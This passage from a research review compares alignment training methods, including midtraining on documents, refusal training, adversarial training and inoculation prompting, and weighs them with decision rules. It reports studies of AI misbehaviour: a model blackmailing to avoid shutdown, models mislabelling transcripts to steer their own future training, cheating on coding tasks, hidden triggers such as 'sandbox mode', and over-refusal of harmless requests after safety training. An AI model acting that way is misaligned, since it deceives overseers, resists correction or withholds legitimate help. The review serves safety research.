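More fine-tuning can also close the gap. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, using one seed. Midtraining was ahead at nearly every amount, and on Qwen2.5 it needed only about a fortieth of the fine-tuning data to match ordinary fine-tuning. But on Qwen3, fine-tuning with written reasoning eventually reached almost zero misbehaviour without midtraining. The test can't distinguish the methods at that point, so midtraining may still help in harder situations.

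Reports on larger commercial models are also encouraging. According to Baines and colleagues, the documents about the constitution that Kutasov and colleagues used at Anthropic improved behaviour in agentic tests that training had not covered, and the gain could last through reinforcement learning. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) followed up Li's work on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and found that fine-tuning on chats robustly instilled the traits they wanted, including out-of-distribution.

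### What a few contrary examples can undo

Baines and colleagues built their trading world to check how much the fine-tuning data matters. They fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest crew, so the examples were consistent with either following the Charter or minimizing price. Then they tested it on assignments where the Charter's choice was not the cheapest crew. GLM-4.5-Air, an open model of about 110 billion parameters, followed the Charter 90% of the time after training on documents about it, compared with 37% for a control model trained on unrelated text.

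The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk violated the Charter by picking the cheapest crew. The midtrained model then followed the Charter in 13% of its choices, down from 90%. The reverse change reduced profit-seeking in a Coin-trained model from 92% to 46%.

The controls show how much of the midtraining effect was left:

| Model | Ambiguous examples only: control → midtrained | With 2% contrary examples: control → midtrained |
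|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% → 65% | 8% → 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% → 75% | 10% → 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 37% → 90% | 5% → 13% |

In GLM-4.5-Air, the benefit of midtraining shrank from 53 points to 8, and in the two smaller models it disappeared. About five times as much midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's figure only from 13% to 17%. The documents had little effect on Gemma 3 4B, a still smaller model, even with purely ambiguous examples.

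The models may have learned what the data taught them, since the 164 examples were the only ones in fine-tuning that showed what to do when the motives conflict. In the odds formula, if each were 5% more probable under Coin than under the Charter, together they would shift the odds by a factor of 1.05^164, or about 3,000, which would easily outweigh a starting advantage of 9 to 1. This makes the result less surprising, but it is still worrying because developers would use midtraining partly to protect a model against flaws in later data. A faulty reward in reinforcement learning could easily favour the wrong motive in 2% of examples.

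The change did not show up in ordinary conversation. The researchers asked both versions of GLM-4.5-Air about the Charter, how they would choose a crew, and whether they would put a fairness rule above profit. The version that now followed the Charter 13% of the time described the rules about as accurately as the other, and its answers supported them about as often. A developer who relied on interviews would have judged the two versions equally aligned.

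Contrary examples did less damage in Li's email scenarios. Baines and colleagues rebuilt that experiment on Qwen2.5-32B and reversed a share of the fine-tuning answers. Reversing 2% raised misbehaviour from 6% to 31% in the midtrained model and from 44% to 65% in the model without midtraining, so the advantage of midtraining barely changed, from 38 points to 34. With 20% reversed, misbehaviour in the midtrained model reached 67%, about the level of a model with no alignment training.

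The other 98% of the examples probably explain the difference. In the email experiment, they clearly demonstrated the intended conduct, so the contrary examples were a small minority of the relevant evidence. In the trading world, they were neutral, so they did not counteract the 164. If this is right, documents work best alongside fine-tuning that already encourages the same behavior.

### Rules that nobody demonstrated

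Clear examples of the right behaviour also had a large effect. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the ambiguous examples with ones that favoured the Charter, the control version of GLM-4.5-Air rose from 37% to 77%, even though it had not been trained on any documents about the Charter. The control version of Gemma 3 27B rose from 43% to 85%, more than the documents alone achieved. When a developer can demonstrate the desired conduct, a few good examples may provide much of the benefit with fewer resources.

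The stronger argument for midtraining is that it may teach conduct that a developer can't demonstrate because the situation is too rare or too unlike anything in training. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on examples that always followed the Charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. The midtraining documents covered all seven. Every model learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without midtraining. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with midtraining and 19% without it. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. These are real gains, but a developer couldn't rely on a model that follows an important rule only half the time.

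Even those gains came partly from worked cases in the documents. They shrank when the researchers replaced documents containing worked cases on the two clauses with general descriptions of the same length. In a separate test on Gemma 3 12B, the researchers removed worked cases for every clause and went back to ambiguous fine-tuning. The model then made Charter choices 37% of the time, compared with 65% with the usual documents and 22% with none.

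The result was worse in a second invented setting, a programming language called "Python 4". The researchers wrote documents about its rules, then fine-tuned models on programs that used four of the rules and tested them on four others that the programs never used. The models had partly learned these other four rules from the documents, but they used them less after fine-tuning. In the 110-billion-parameter model, use of those rules fell from 75% to 50% after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, and in a 12-billion-parameter model it fell from 48% to 9%.

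The larger models were trained on more of the documents, in proportion to their size, which may explain why they seemed to retain them better. When every model was trained on the same amount, the 110-billion-parameter model fell from 41% to 11%, much like the small one.

The gain was also smaller when reinforcement learning replaced supervised fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues added the effect of midtraining to a version of Gemma 4 that its maker had already post-trained, then taught it the ambiguous assignments by one method or the other. The paper reports a 34% gain in Charter choices with supervised fine-tuning, although its full table of results implies about 20 points. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the gain was 8%, and both the midtrained model and its control came to prefer the cheapest crew.

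When the model could reason in writing first, it was moderately more inclined to follow the Charter before reinforcement learning, and slightly less so after it. It still had the information from midtraining, since it often recalled the Charter in its reasoning, sometimes word for word, but then it picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was disregarding them.

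### A test in a commercial-style pipeline

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the approach of Tice and colleagues on a model closer to a commercial one. The researchers started with three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about well-behaved AI systems, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering.

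On Tice's own two-option questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than Tice had found. This order did not hold on the chat tests, which covered deception in realistic conversations, blackmail, and following OpenAI's published rules for its models, among other things. The model trained on documents about good AI systems and the one trained on documents about bad ones scored about the same on all but two of these tests. The first did better on blackmail, and the second did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. On tests of agents, which included cheating on impossible programming tasks and secretly breaking rules, the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

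Both copies of the model trained on documents about AI behaviour did at least as well on every chat test as the copy that was not. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of how the AIs in the stories behaved. That would be some benefit, but not the one a developer intends when writing a specification.

This result may not generalize. The training used no ordinary text alongside the documents, and 230,000 documents may have been too few. The documents were also fictional scenarios rather than explanations of a specification. Most importantly, the researchers left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. According to Li, documents work mainly by shaping what a model learns from later examples of good conduct. This experiment included no such examples, so it did not test the combination that produced Li's best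 results.

### One variant at three sizes

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) instead used documents to limit what a model learns from bad data. Their documents describe AI systems that misbehave in a special "quarantine" mode, marked by an invented token, and behave well everywhere else. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on harmful medical, financial and sporting advice, with a prompt stating that it was in quarantine mode, and tested it without that prompt. Ideally, the model would drop the harmful behavior but keep harmless features of the same data, such as answering in German.

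The method was developed on Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from Nvidia with 120 billion parameters. Compared with a model that had the same prompts but no documents, harmful advice fell from 49% to 21%, and misbehaviour on other topics fell from 41% to 17%. The same recipe had no consistent benefit for the 30-billion-parameter model in the family. The 550-billion-parameter model behaved much better on other topics but gave harmful advice about as often as before.

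Inoculation prompting, a simpler method that needs no documents, did at least as well as midtraining in most of these tests. The developer prompts the model to give harmful advice while training it on the bad data, then drops that instruction. In the supervised experiments, models trained this way gave harmful advice less often than midtrained models and misbehaved about as much elsewhere. Midtraining did better in one reinforcement learning experiment, where the version with the broadest mix of documents kept misbehaviour close to zero with every seed, while inoculation prompting failed with at least one. Inoculation prompting again did better when the model also had to follow formatting instructions.

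O'Brien and colleagues trained nine models on increasing quantities of documents, from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. The rate of harmful advice was lowest, at 26%, with 300 million tokens, but unexpectedly rose again to 38% with the largest quantity. They suggest that a model trained on very many descriptions of misbehaviour may start to learn the misbehaviour without the condition attached to it. They have not tested this explanation.

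The harmful behavior also spread beyond quarantine mode. Telling the finished model that it was in "sandbox mode", a phrase the fine-tuning prompts never used, raised the rate of harmful advice from 21% to 38%. Developers often run models in environments they call sandboxes, so this trigger could plausibly occur in practice.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Model size | Subject of the documents | Training afterwards | Tests |
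|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | AI systems acting well | Chat fine-tuning, then preference training | Two-option questions |
| Li and colleagues | 8 and 32 billion | A specification and its reasons | Examples that fit the specification | Preferences; email agents |
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | AI systems acting well (Tice's documents) | Reasoning training without safety training | Questions, chats and agents |
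| Baines and colleagues | 4 to about 110 billion | A fictional charter | Ambiguous, supportive or contrary examples | Choices between two motives |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 30 to 550 billion | Misbehaviour confined to one mode | Deliberately harmful examples | Mostly open-ended questions |

Any two rows of this table differ in several ways, so we can't tell what caused a difference in their results. Comparisons within a row are a better guide to causes.

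The content of the documents matters. Li and colleagues compared specifications using equal amounts of training text. Given bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused its own safety policies to justify a harmful act in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, while adding explanations of the existing rules reduced it to 2%. Baines's controlled comparison, which removed worked cases, also suggests that content matters. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that documents about a quarantine mode in which AI systems harmlessly talk about baking also reduced misbehaviour, though by less. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from something other than the intended message.

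Document content does not explain the gap between Tice and OpenAI well, since both used documents from the same collection. How much the tests differed from the documents seems a more promising explanation. OpenAI gave the same three models all the tests, and the differences between the models shrank as the tests became less like the documents. Changes in the models or their training cannot explain this pattern, but differences in the tests' difficulty or in how graders scored them might. Tice also tested unfamiliar questions, but these had the same two-option form as the rest, so the results are weak evidence about whether gains carry over to tests less like the documents.

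But distance from the training data can't fully explain the results either. Li's email agents worked in a format quite unlike the documents or the fine-tuning conversations, yet the benefit was large. The specification had, however, discussed the specific temptation the agents faced. Perhaps the benefits of training on documents carry over to new formats more easily than to new subjects. This is a guess, because no experiment has yet varied format and subject separately.

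The best-supported explanation is later training. Replacing 164 examples, with everything else fixed, was enough to change the outcome in the trading world, and so was moving from imitation to reinforcement learning. Even harmless training can wear the effect away. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associate AI systems with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage had disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training. (The first model had also seen far more relevant text, so the initial gap doesn't isolate the benefit of using documents.)

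Tice's effect, by contrast, survived later training on two million conversations. The amount of later training is therefore unlikely to determine whether the effect lasts, though Tice also used far more documents. The fit between the training stages may matter more. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short reflections in an assistant's voice into pretraining text. They found that the benefits shrank if later fine-tuning did not present the assistant as the same character.

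Minder and colleagues also tested when to introduce the material. They trained models of 3 billion parameters on the same reflections, either from the start of pretraining or only at the end. The late version resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the early one, but it followed the written constitution less closely and showed no improvement on moral dilemmas that training had not covered. Tice and colleagues had found that timing mattered much less. After fine-tuning, misbehaviour was 13.2% with documents throughout and 15.2% with documents only at the very end. Both comparisons were controlled, and their results may differ because a reflection written in the assistant's own voice works differently from a story about another AI system.

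The effect of model size is harder to judge, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the quantity and mix of documents by testing them on the 120-billion-parameter model, then used the same settings at the other two sizes. The 30-billion-parameter model might have responded to settings chosen for it. The experiment therefore shows that settings tuned at one size can fail at another, which a developer about to train a larger model needs to know. It doesn't show that the method itself stops working at any particular size.

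The remaining possibility is chance, which most of these experiments could not measure. Tice and colleagues ran one seed per condition because each run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and Baines and colleagues also mostly used one seed. O'Brien and colleagues found that misbehavior began at very different times in reinforcement learning runs with different seeds. When they retrained their main 120-billion-parameter model on a fresh set of documents, its rate of harmful advice was 26% instead of 21%. Differences of that size, such as those between the midtrained and control models after contrary examples, could easily be noise, but a fall from 90% to 13% is almost certainly too large to be.

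Midtraining can be quite repeatable when nothing else changes. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct much of Li's training pipeline, including the general instruction data, and still got 6% misbehaviour on Qwen2.5-32B, compared with the 5% Li reported. Most of the known variation comes from differences between set-ups, especially in what the model learns after midtraining. A developer could repeat the whole recipe with several seeds, get the same good result every time, and still lose most of the improvement by changing 2% of the fine-tuning data.

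## More predictable methods and what their predictability covers

Developers who want steadier results than midtraining has given so far usually use four older kinds of training. They give the model good responses to imitate, train it on cases close to a failure they have already found, reward it for harmless behaviour, or attack it and train it on the attacks that succeeded. All four are considered dependable, and they mostly are on the tests that developers built for them. It is much less clear how dependable they are elsewhere, because a method can give almost the same result with every seed and at every model size yet produce models that fail in situations unlike their training.

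### Refusal training at several sizes

Results on refusing harmful requests are the easiest to compare. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Their method uses two copies of the same model. The teacher has an extra prompt about refusing harmful requests. The student answers without it, and training shifts the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. EOPSA makes this shift at only about 2% of tokens, mostly where the teacher turns towards caution or refusal, for example by preferring "but" or "illegal". Training also starts with short stretches of text, because the teacher is worse at correcting a response that has been going wrong for a long time.

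The average share of harmful requests that the model handled safely across four tests rose from 79.6% to 99.2% in Qwen3-14B and from 74.0% to 99.7% in Qwen3-32B. Liu and colleagues also compared EOPSA with other methods on three smaller models. Higher figures in the table mean the model was safer. The last column shows results against GCG, an attack that uses access to a model's internals to find a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply.

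| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B against GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training added | 54% | 71% | 45% | 79% |
| STAR-1 (imitating safe responses) | 88% | 93% | 92% | 55% |
| ThinkSafe (imitating the model's own safe responses) | 79% | 93% | 70% | 88% |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 84% | 95% | 85% | not tested |
| OPSA (matching a teacher on all tokens) | 89% | 97% | 93% | 63% |
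| EOPSA | 91% | 98% | 96% | 83% |

On the standard tests, every method except ThinkSafe stays within about 12 points across the three models, which looks fairly predictable. The GCG results don't follow the same order. STAR-1 and OPSA left Qwen3-4B easier to break than it was with no added training, while ThinkSafe, the least steady method on the standard tests, did best. Liu and colleagues used 100 requests for this attack, so the standard error of each figure is 3 to 5 points. EOPSA's 83% is therefore indistinguishable from the untrained model's 79%, but the drop to 55% is too large to be measurement noise. (EOPSA did stop every attempt by two other attacks, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request.)

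The evidence on random seeds is weaker than the evidence on model sizes. Liu and colleagues give a spread over three evaluation runs for their mathematics, science and programming tests but none for safety, and they picked the best snapshot of each model for the final tests. Llama Guard, an automated classifier, rated the safety of the responses and also supplied GRPO's reward on harmful requests, so GRPO may have learned that classifier's standards in particular. After EOPSA training, the 32-billion-parameter model failed to help fully with 7.4% of harmless requests, up from 1.4%.

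All of these tests present a harmful request and check whether the model complies. A score of 99.7% is good evidence about how the model handles requests of that kind, but almost no evidence about whether it would sabotage a project or cheat on a programming task while working as an agent.

### Training on successful attacks

The evidence for adversarial training across seeds and model sizes is better, though it covers only small models. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (FAR.AI, 2024) studied models of 7 million to 1 billion parameters that sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. The attacks added ten tokens to the end of a text to make the model misclassify it. In each round of training, the researchers attacked the model, added 200 attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data and fine-tuned the model again.

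Without adversarial training, larger models were only slightly harder to fool on average. Chance differences, such as the random seed or which late pretraining snapshot the researchers started from, could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. With adversarial training, robustness rose much more regularly with size across three fine-tuning seeds, with one exception among the smallest models. The researchers found no simple formula linking size and robustness.

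FAR.AI also trained models against random tokens and then attacked them with GCG, an attack not used in that training. The protection carried over only in the larger models. FAR.AI suggests that these models may have learned a general rule, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. If so, the rule would do little against an attack that rewords the whole message.

### Training close to a known failure

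The most complete account of training against a specific failure concerns blackmail. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. In one version, it did so 96% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues then looked for the cause and tried several remedies.

The researchers attributed most of the misbehaviour to a gap in the training. Nearly all of the harmlessness training for Claude 4 had used ordinary chats without tools. Rewarding harmless behaviour had worked as expected in chat, but an agent in an unfamiliar situation seemed to fall back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. When the researchers ran a scaled-down version of the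 existing alignment training on a smaller model, misbehaviour in these tests fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

Training on scenarios like those in the tests produced the fall from 22% to 15% described earlier, and other training data lowered the rate much further. Both figures are averages over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
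|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, keeping only responses that resist the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations giving ethical advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The fall from 15% to 3% came from changing how the assistant explained itself. It did the right thing in both datasets, but in the first it often just continued its task. To get better responses, the researchers generated them with an added instruction in the prompt, for example to work openly and leave final decisions to people, then deleted the instruction before training.

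Training on near-copies of the test nearly eliminated the misconduct that the test measures, but it brought no comparable improvement on Anthropic's broader automated audit, which covers many other kinds of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes the evidence of a problem while leaving much of the problem in place. Only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on these scenarios.

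### Advice, documents and varied rewards

In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma. For example, a security engineer at a power company might ask whether to let automated defences act without human approval, and the assistant helps them think it through. The assistant has no tools and nothing to gain, so the data look quite unlike the blackmail test. Yet training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of that test. The model trained on the conversations also did best on an older version of the broader audit.

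The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no training. A developer who skipped that step might conclude that advice data don't work, so the method's predictability depends on the process used to write its data.

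The researchers compared many datasets on the same three tests, so this result also reflects some selection, and the tests were not entirely independent by the end. The audit result is stronger evidence that the improvement was general.

The document training described in the previous section, which used a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, separately cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The baseline was higher because the experiment started from a pretrained model with only a little general chat training, so this drop isn't directly comparable with the fall from 22% to 1%. The blackmail rate kept falling as the researchers enlarged the collection, up to about 350 million tokens. Adding some 12,000 stories, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations, cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. However, the model had not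 fully taken on the character, since it answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself.

Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether these gains would last through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model (Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line). One had only general fine-tuning. The other three were also trained on the documents, followed by general data, examples of harmless conduct, or questions and answers about the model's values. The better-aligned versions kept their lead during reinforcement learning, both in avoiding misconduct and in behaving admirably, and all of them continued to improve.

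This was a favourable test, because the researchers used only tasks that reward harmlessness. Reinforcement learning for programming or other skills could pull a model in another direction, as the trading experiments with ambiguous examples showed. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when the rewards encourage it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not protect models against the wider misalignment that reward hacking can cause.

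Varying the reinforcement learning tasks helped too. The researchers added tool descriptions and more elaborate system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message) to chats containing harmful requests. The requests stayed the same and the tools were useless for the task, but models trained on a mixture that included these chats improved somewhat faster on the agent tests.

Anthropic got its best results by combining methods. Training on documents before reinforcement learning produced a better final model than reinforcement learning alone, and explaining the principles while also demonstrating the conduct seemed to work better than doing either by itself. This offers some reassurance to a developer who worries that one method might fail, because the others may still help. The evidence that these results are repeatable is weaker, because Anthropic changed many other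 parts of the training in the production models that improved, and most of the controlled experiments used its small and mid-sized models.

### What a clean score leaves out

Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have not blackmailed anyone in the original test. There is a simple way to work out how much a perfect score is worth. If a model's true misbehaviour rate is p, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit:

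p ≈ 3 / n

If 1,000 test episodes produce no failures, a failure rate above 0.3% is unlikely. But this calculation assumes that later situations come from the same range as those in the test, and running more episodes of the same test can't check that assumption.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in other simulated settings. In one, models judged whether an AI system in a transcript had followed its instructions. In every transcript the system had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers also told the models in the prompt that examples with this label would be used to train future models not to behave this way.

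Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 74.4%. When the prompt reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. In some of their written reasoning, the models acknowledged the correct answer and then rejected it because of its effect on training. A stricter definition of the labels lowered Mythos Preview's rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give a label.

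These rates don't measure how often Claude models mislabel transcripts in normal use, because the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and used only 18 transcripts, on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. They also didn't compare models with and without the newer alignment training. Training a model to reason about ethics may both reduce blackmail and make the model more willing to act on its own moral judgement in a case like this, but that is a guess. Whether or not it is right, the clean blackmail score did not predict the mislabelling.

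### Inoculation prompting as a simple baseline

Inoculation prompting did at least as well as midtraining in most of the quarantine experiments. It suits training data that are useful but also demonstrate something bad, such as programs that pass the tests by cheating. Developers add an instruction to misbehave during training, which already accounts for the cheating, so the model is less likely to cheat once they remove the instruction. The method takes almost no extra work, which makes it a natural baseline for more elaborate ones.

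*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on cheating in code, flattery about mathematics answers, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. The researchers averaged most results over at least five training runs. With a suitable prompt, the method reduced the bad behaviour in all four settings and largely kept the skills the developers wanted.

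The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. In the mathematics task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the method much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest trying candidate prompts on the model before training and choosing the one that brings out the most bad behaviour. In four of their five cases, the amount of bad behaviour a prompt brought out predicted how well it would work, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This test failed with a model without instruction training, because none of the prompts made that model cheat beforehand.

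Results in reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated nearly every time during training with the instruction, but almost never after the researchers removed it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) cite other work in which the method gave only partial protection. They also note that Anthropic used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

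A user can sometimes bring the bad behaviour back by typing the training instruction. Africa and Holmes tried to prevent this by replacing the English instruction with an invented token, which they removed from the finished model. They tested the method on three models of about 30 billion parameters, with three seeds each. When one of these models was trained on reckless sports advice, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time if training had used that instruction and 0.1% if it had used the token. The method failed against sycophancy and harassment. On two of the three models, an attacker with access to the weights could still recover much of the behaviour, and Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides it rather than deleting it.

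### Good behaviour that depends on the prompt

Several other common remedies can hide misbehaviour in a similar way. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code alone makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned it on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

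If one request in ten arrived in that format, the overall rate would be at least 2.2%, more than five times the rate measured by the standard test. Training on the harmless conversations afterwards, instead of mixing them in, worked much better in GPT-4o. After 10,000 of them, the rate with the Python instruction was 0.41%, still above the original model's rate.

Their experiments with inoculation prompting show how a result can be steady on one test and erratic on another. They trained GPT-4.1 on data containing 90 harmless-looking facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in the format used for those facts. They then repeated the training with ten seeds, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Tested without that instruction, nine of the ten models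 almost never claimed to be Hitler. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the nine never did, while others did up to 90% of the time.

A developer who looked only at the standard test would have called this method predictable because nine in ten results were good. But the runs also varied in behaviour that the test didn't cover. O'Brien and colleagues found something similar with their quarantine token. English synonyms for it often still triggered the misbehaviour, but the strength of the effect varied widely between seeds.

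These weaknesses also depend on details that developers can change. With a different inoculation instruction, the Hitler persona disappeared in every run and came back only under prompts very similar to the instruction. Training a model on its own responses reduced the problem in some models, as did including written reasoning. Dymkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that a small set of clean examples in varied contexts made unwanted behaviour less likely to appear under unrelated prompts.

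Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies they studied may be worthwhile, because the remedies often lower the misbehaviour rate even when the cue is present. A developer who knows what the bad examples looked like can also include their format and subject in tests. But bad examples may get into a large commercial training set by accident, and then nobody knows which cues to try.

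## Decision rules when the odds are unknown

Developers can't be sure how either kind of method will affect the next model, so they have to choose without reliable odds. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, and the rules don't all lead to the same choice in the earlier invented example. In that example, the misbehaviour rate is 20% with no alignment training and 10% with the predictable method. With the high-variance method, it is 25% with probability 0.3 and 2% otherwise.

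Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, split a choice under uncertainty into two steps. The first is to discard any dominated option, meaning one that another option matches or beats in every possible case and beats in some. Doing nothing is dominated here, because its 20% is always worse than the predictable method's 10%. Neither training method dominates the other, since each does better in one case. The second step is to choose among the remaining options. Dominitz and Manski think there are reasonable ways to do this but no single best one.

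### Averages, worst cases and regret

Under the expected-value rule, a developer multiplies each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the method with the best total. If p is the probability that the high-variance method fails, its expected misbehaviour rate, in per cent, is

(1 − p) × 2 + p × 25 = 2 + 23p

At p = 0.3 this gives the earlier figure of 8.9%, so the high-variance method is better. The two methods tie when 2 + 23p = 10, which gives p = 8/23, or about 0.35. A small error in p could therefore change the choice. If p were 0.4, the expected rate would be 11.2%, and three failures in ten earlier runs would be consistent with either 0.3 or 0.4.

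The expected-value rule requires a credible estimate of p. As applied here, it assumes that harm rises in proportion to the misbehaviour rate. It also values a gamble at its average outcome, which is easier to accept for someone who faces hundreds of similar choices than for a developer with one large training run.

The worst-case rule, also called maximin, needs no probabilities. The developer compares the worst result each method could produce, which is 10% for the predictable method and 25% for the high-variance one, and picks the predictable method. The developer would make the same choice even if the high-variance method failed only once in a million runs. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a 2025 paper on models that combine climate and economics, describes the rule's decisions as often too conservative.

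Under a third rule, minimax regret, the developer asks how much worse each method could turn out than the best choice in the same circumstances:

| Method | Regret if the high-variance method works | Regret if it fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 10 − 2 = 8 points | 0 | 8 points |
| High-variance | 0 | 25 − 10 = 15 points | 15 points |

The predictable method has the smaller maximum regret, so this rule favours it too. Minimax regret and the worst-case rule lead to the same choice only in special cases, as Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, though people sometimes confuse them. If the high-variance method's bad outcome were 15% instead of 25%, its largest regret would fall to 5 points, against 8 for the predictable method, and minimax regret would favour the high-variance method. The worst-case rule would still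 favour the predictable method, because its worst outcome is 10%. The choice under minimax regret changes when the high-variance method's bad outcome is 18%.

Someone who can divide people between two treatments may do better under minimax regret by using both. In Manski's formula, each treatment's share depends on how much better it might turn out to be than the other. A developer that could serve some users with one model and the rest with another would give the high-variance model a share of

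8 / (8 + 15) = 35%

The largest regret would then be 5.2 points, compared with 8 for the predictable model alone. This requires two finished models, so it suits a fine-tuning step that takes little compute better than a frontier run. Using both methods on a single model may not produce an average of the two.

A developer may also know some of the odds but not others. It can then average over the known odds and use minimax regret for the rest. The climate study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this with 100 model structures drawn from published work. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each structure, assigns no probabilities to the structures themselves, and looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them. Guarding against a wrong model called for faster cuts in emissions, so a robust choice is not always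 the one that changes least.

Minimax regret is more favorable to the high-variance method. Suppose the developer accepts that runs fail by chance but knows only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The high-variance method's expected rate then lies between 4.3% and 13.5%. Its largest regret is 3.5 points, compared with 5.7 for the predictable method, so the developer should choose the high-variance method. If p could be as high as 0.6, the high-variance method's largest regret rises to 5.8 points, and the predictable method becomes the better choice by a narrow margin. Minimax regret doesn't need a probability for each case, but the developer still has to decide which cases are possible.

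### When harm is not proportional to the rate

So far, a fall from 25% to 20% has counted as much as a fall from 7% to 2%. But a high misbehaviour rate might do disproportionate harm, for example if many incidents at once overwhelm the people who respond to them. If harm grows with the square of the rate, the expected scores are

predictable method: 10² = 100

high-variance method: 0.7 × 2² + 0.3 × 25² = 190

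The predictable method is now better by a wide margin, even though the developer still uses expected value and the same odds. The break-even probability falls from 0.35 to about 0.15.

Harm can instead level off as the misbehaviour rate rises. Suppose a model gets 50 independent chances to do something catastrophic, and a single success is as bad as several. With the predictable method's misbehaviour rate of 10%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. With the high-variance method, the chance is 64% if the rate turns out to be 2% and almost exactly 100% if it turns out to be 25%. The average is 75%, which is terrible but still better than the predictable method's result. The predictable method's lower worst-case rate provides almost no benefit here, because 10% is already far too high.

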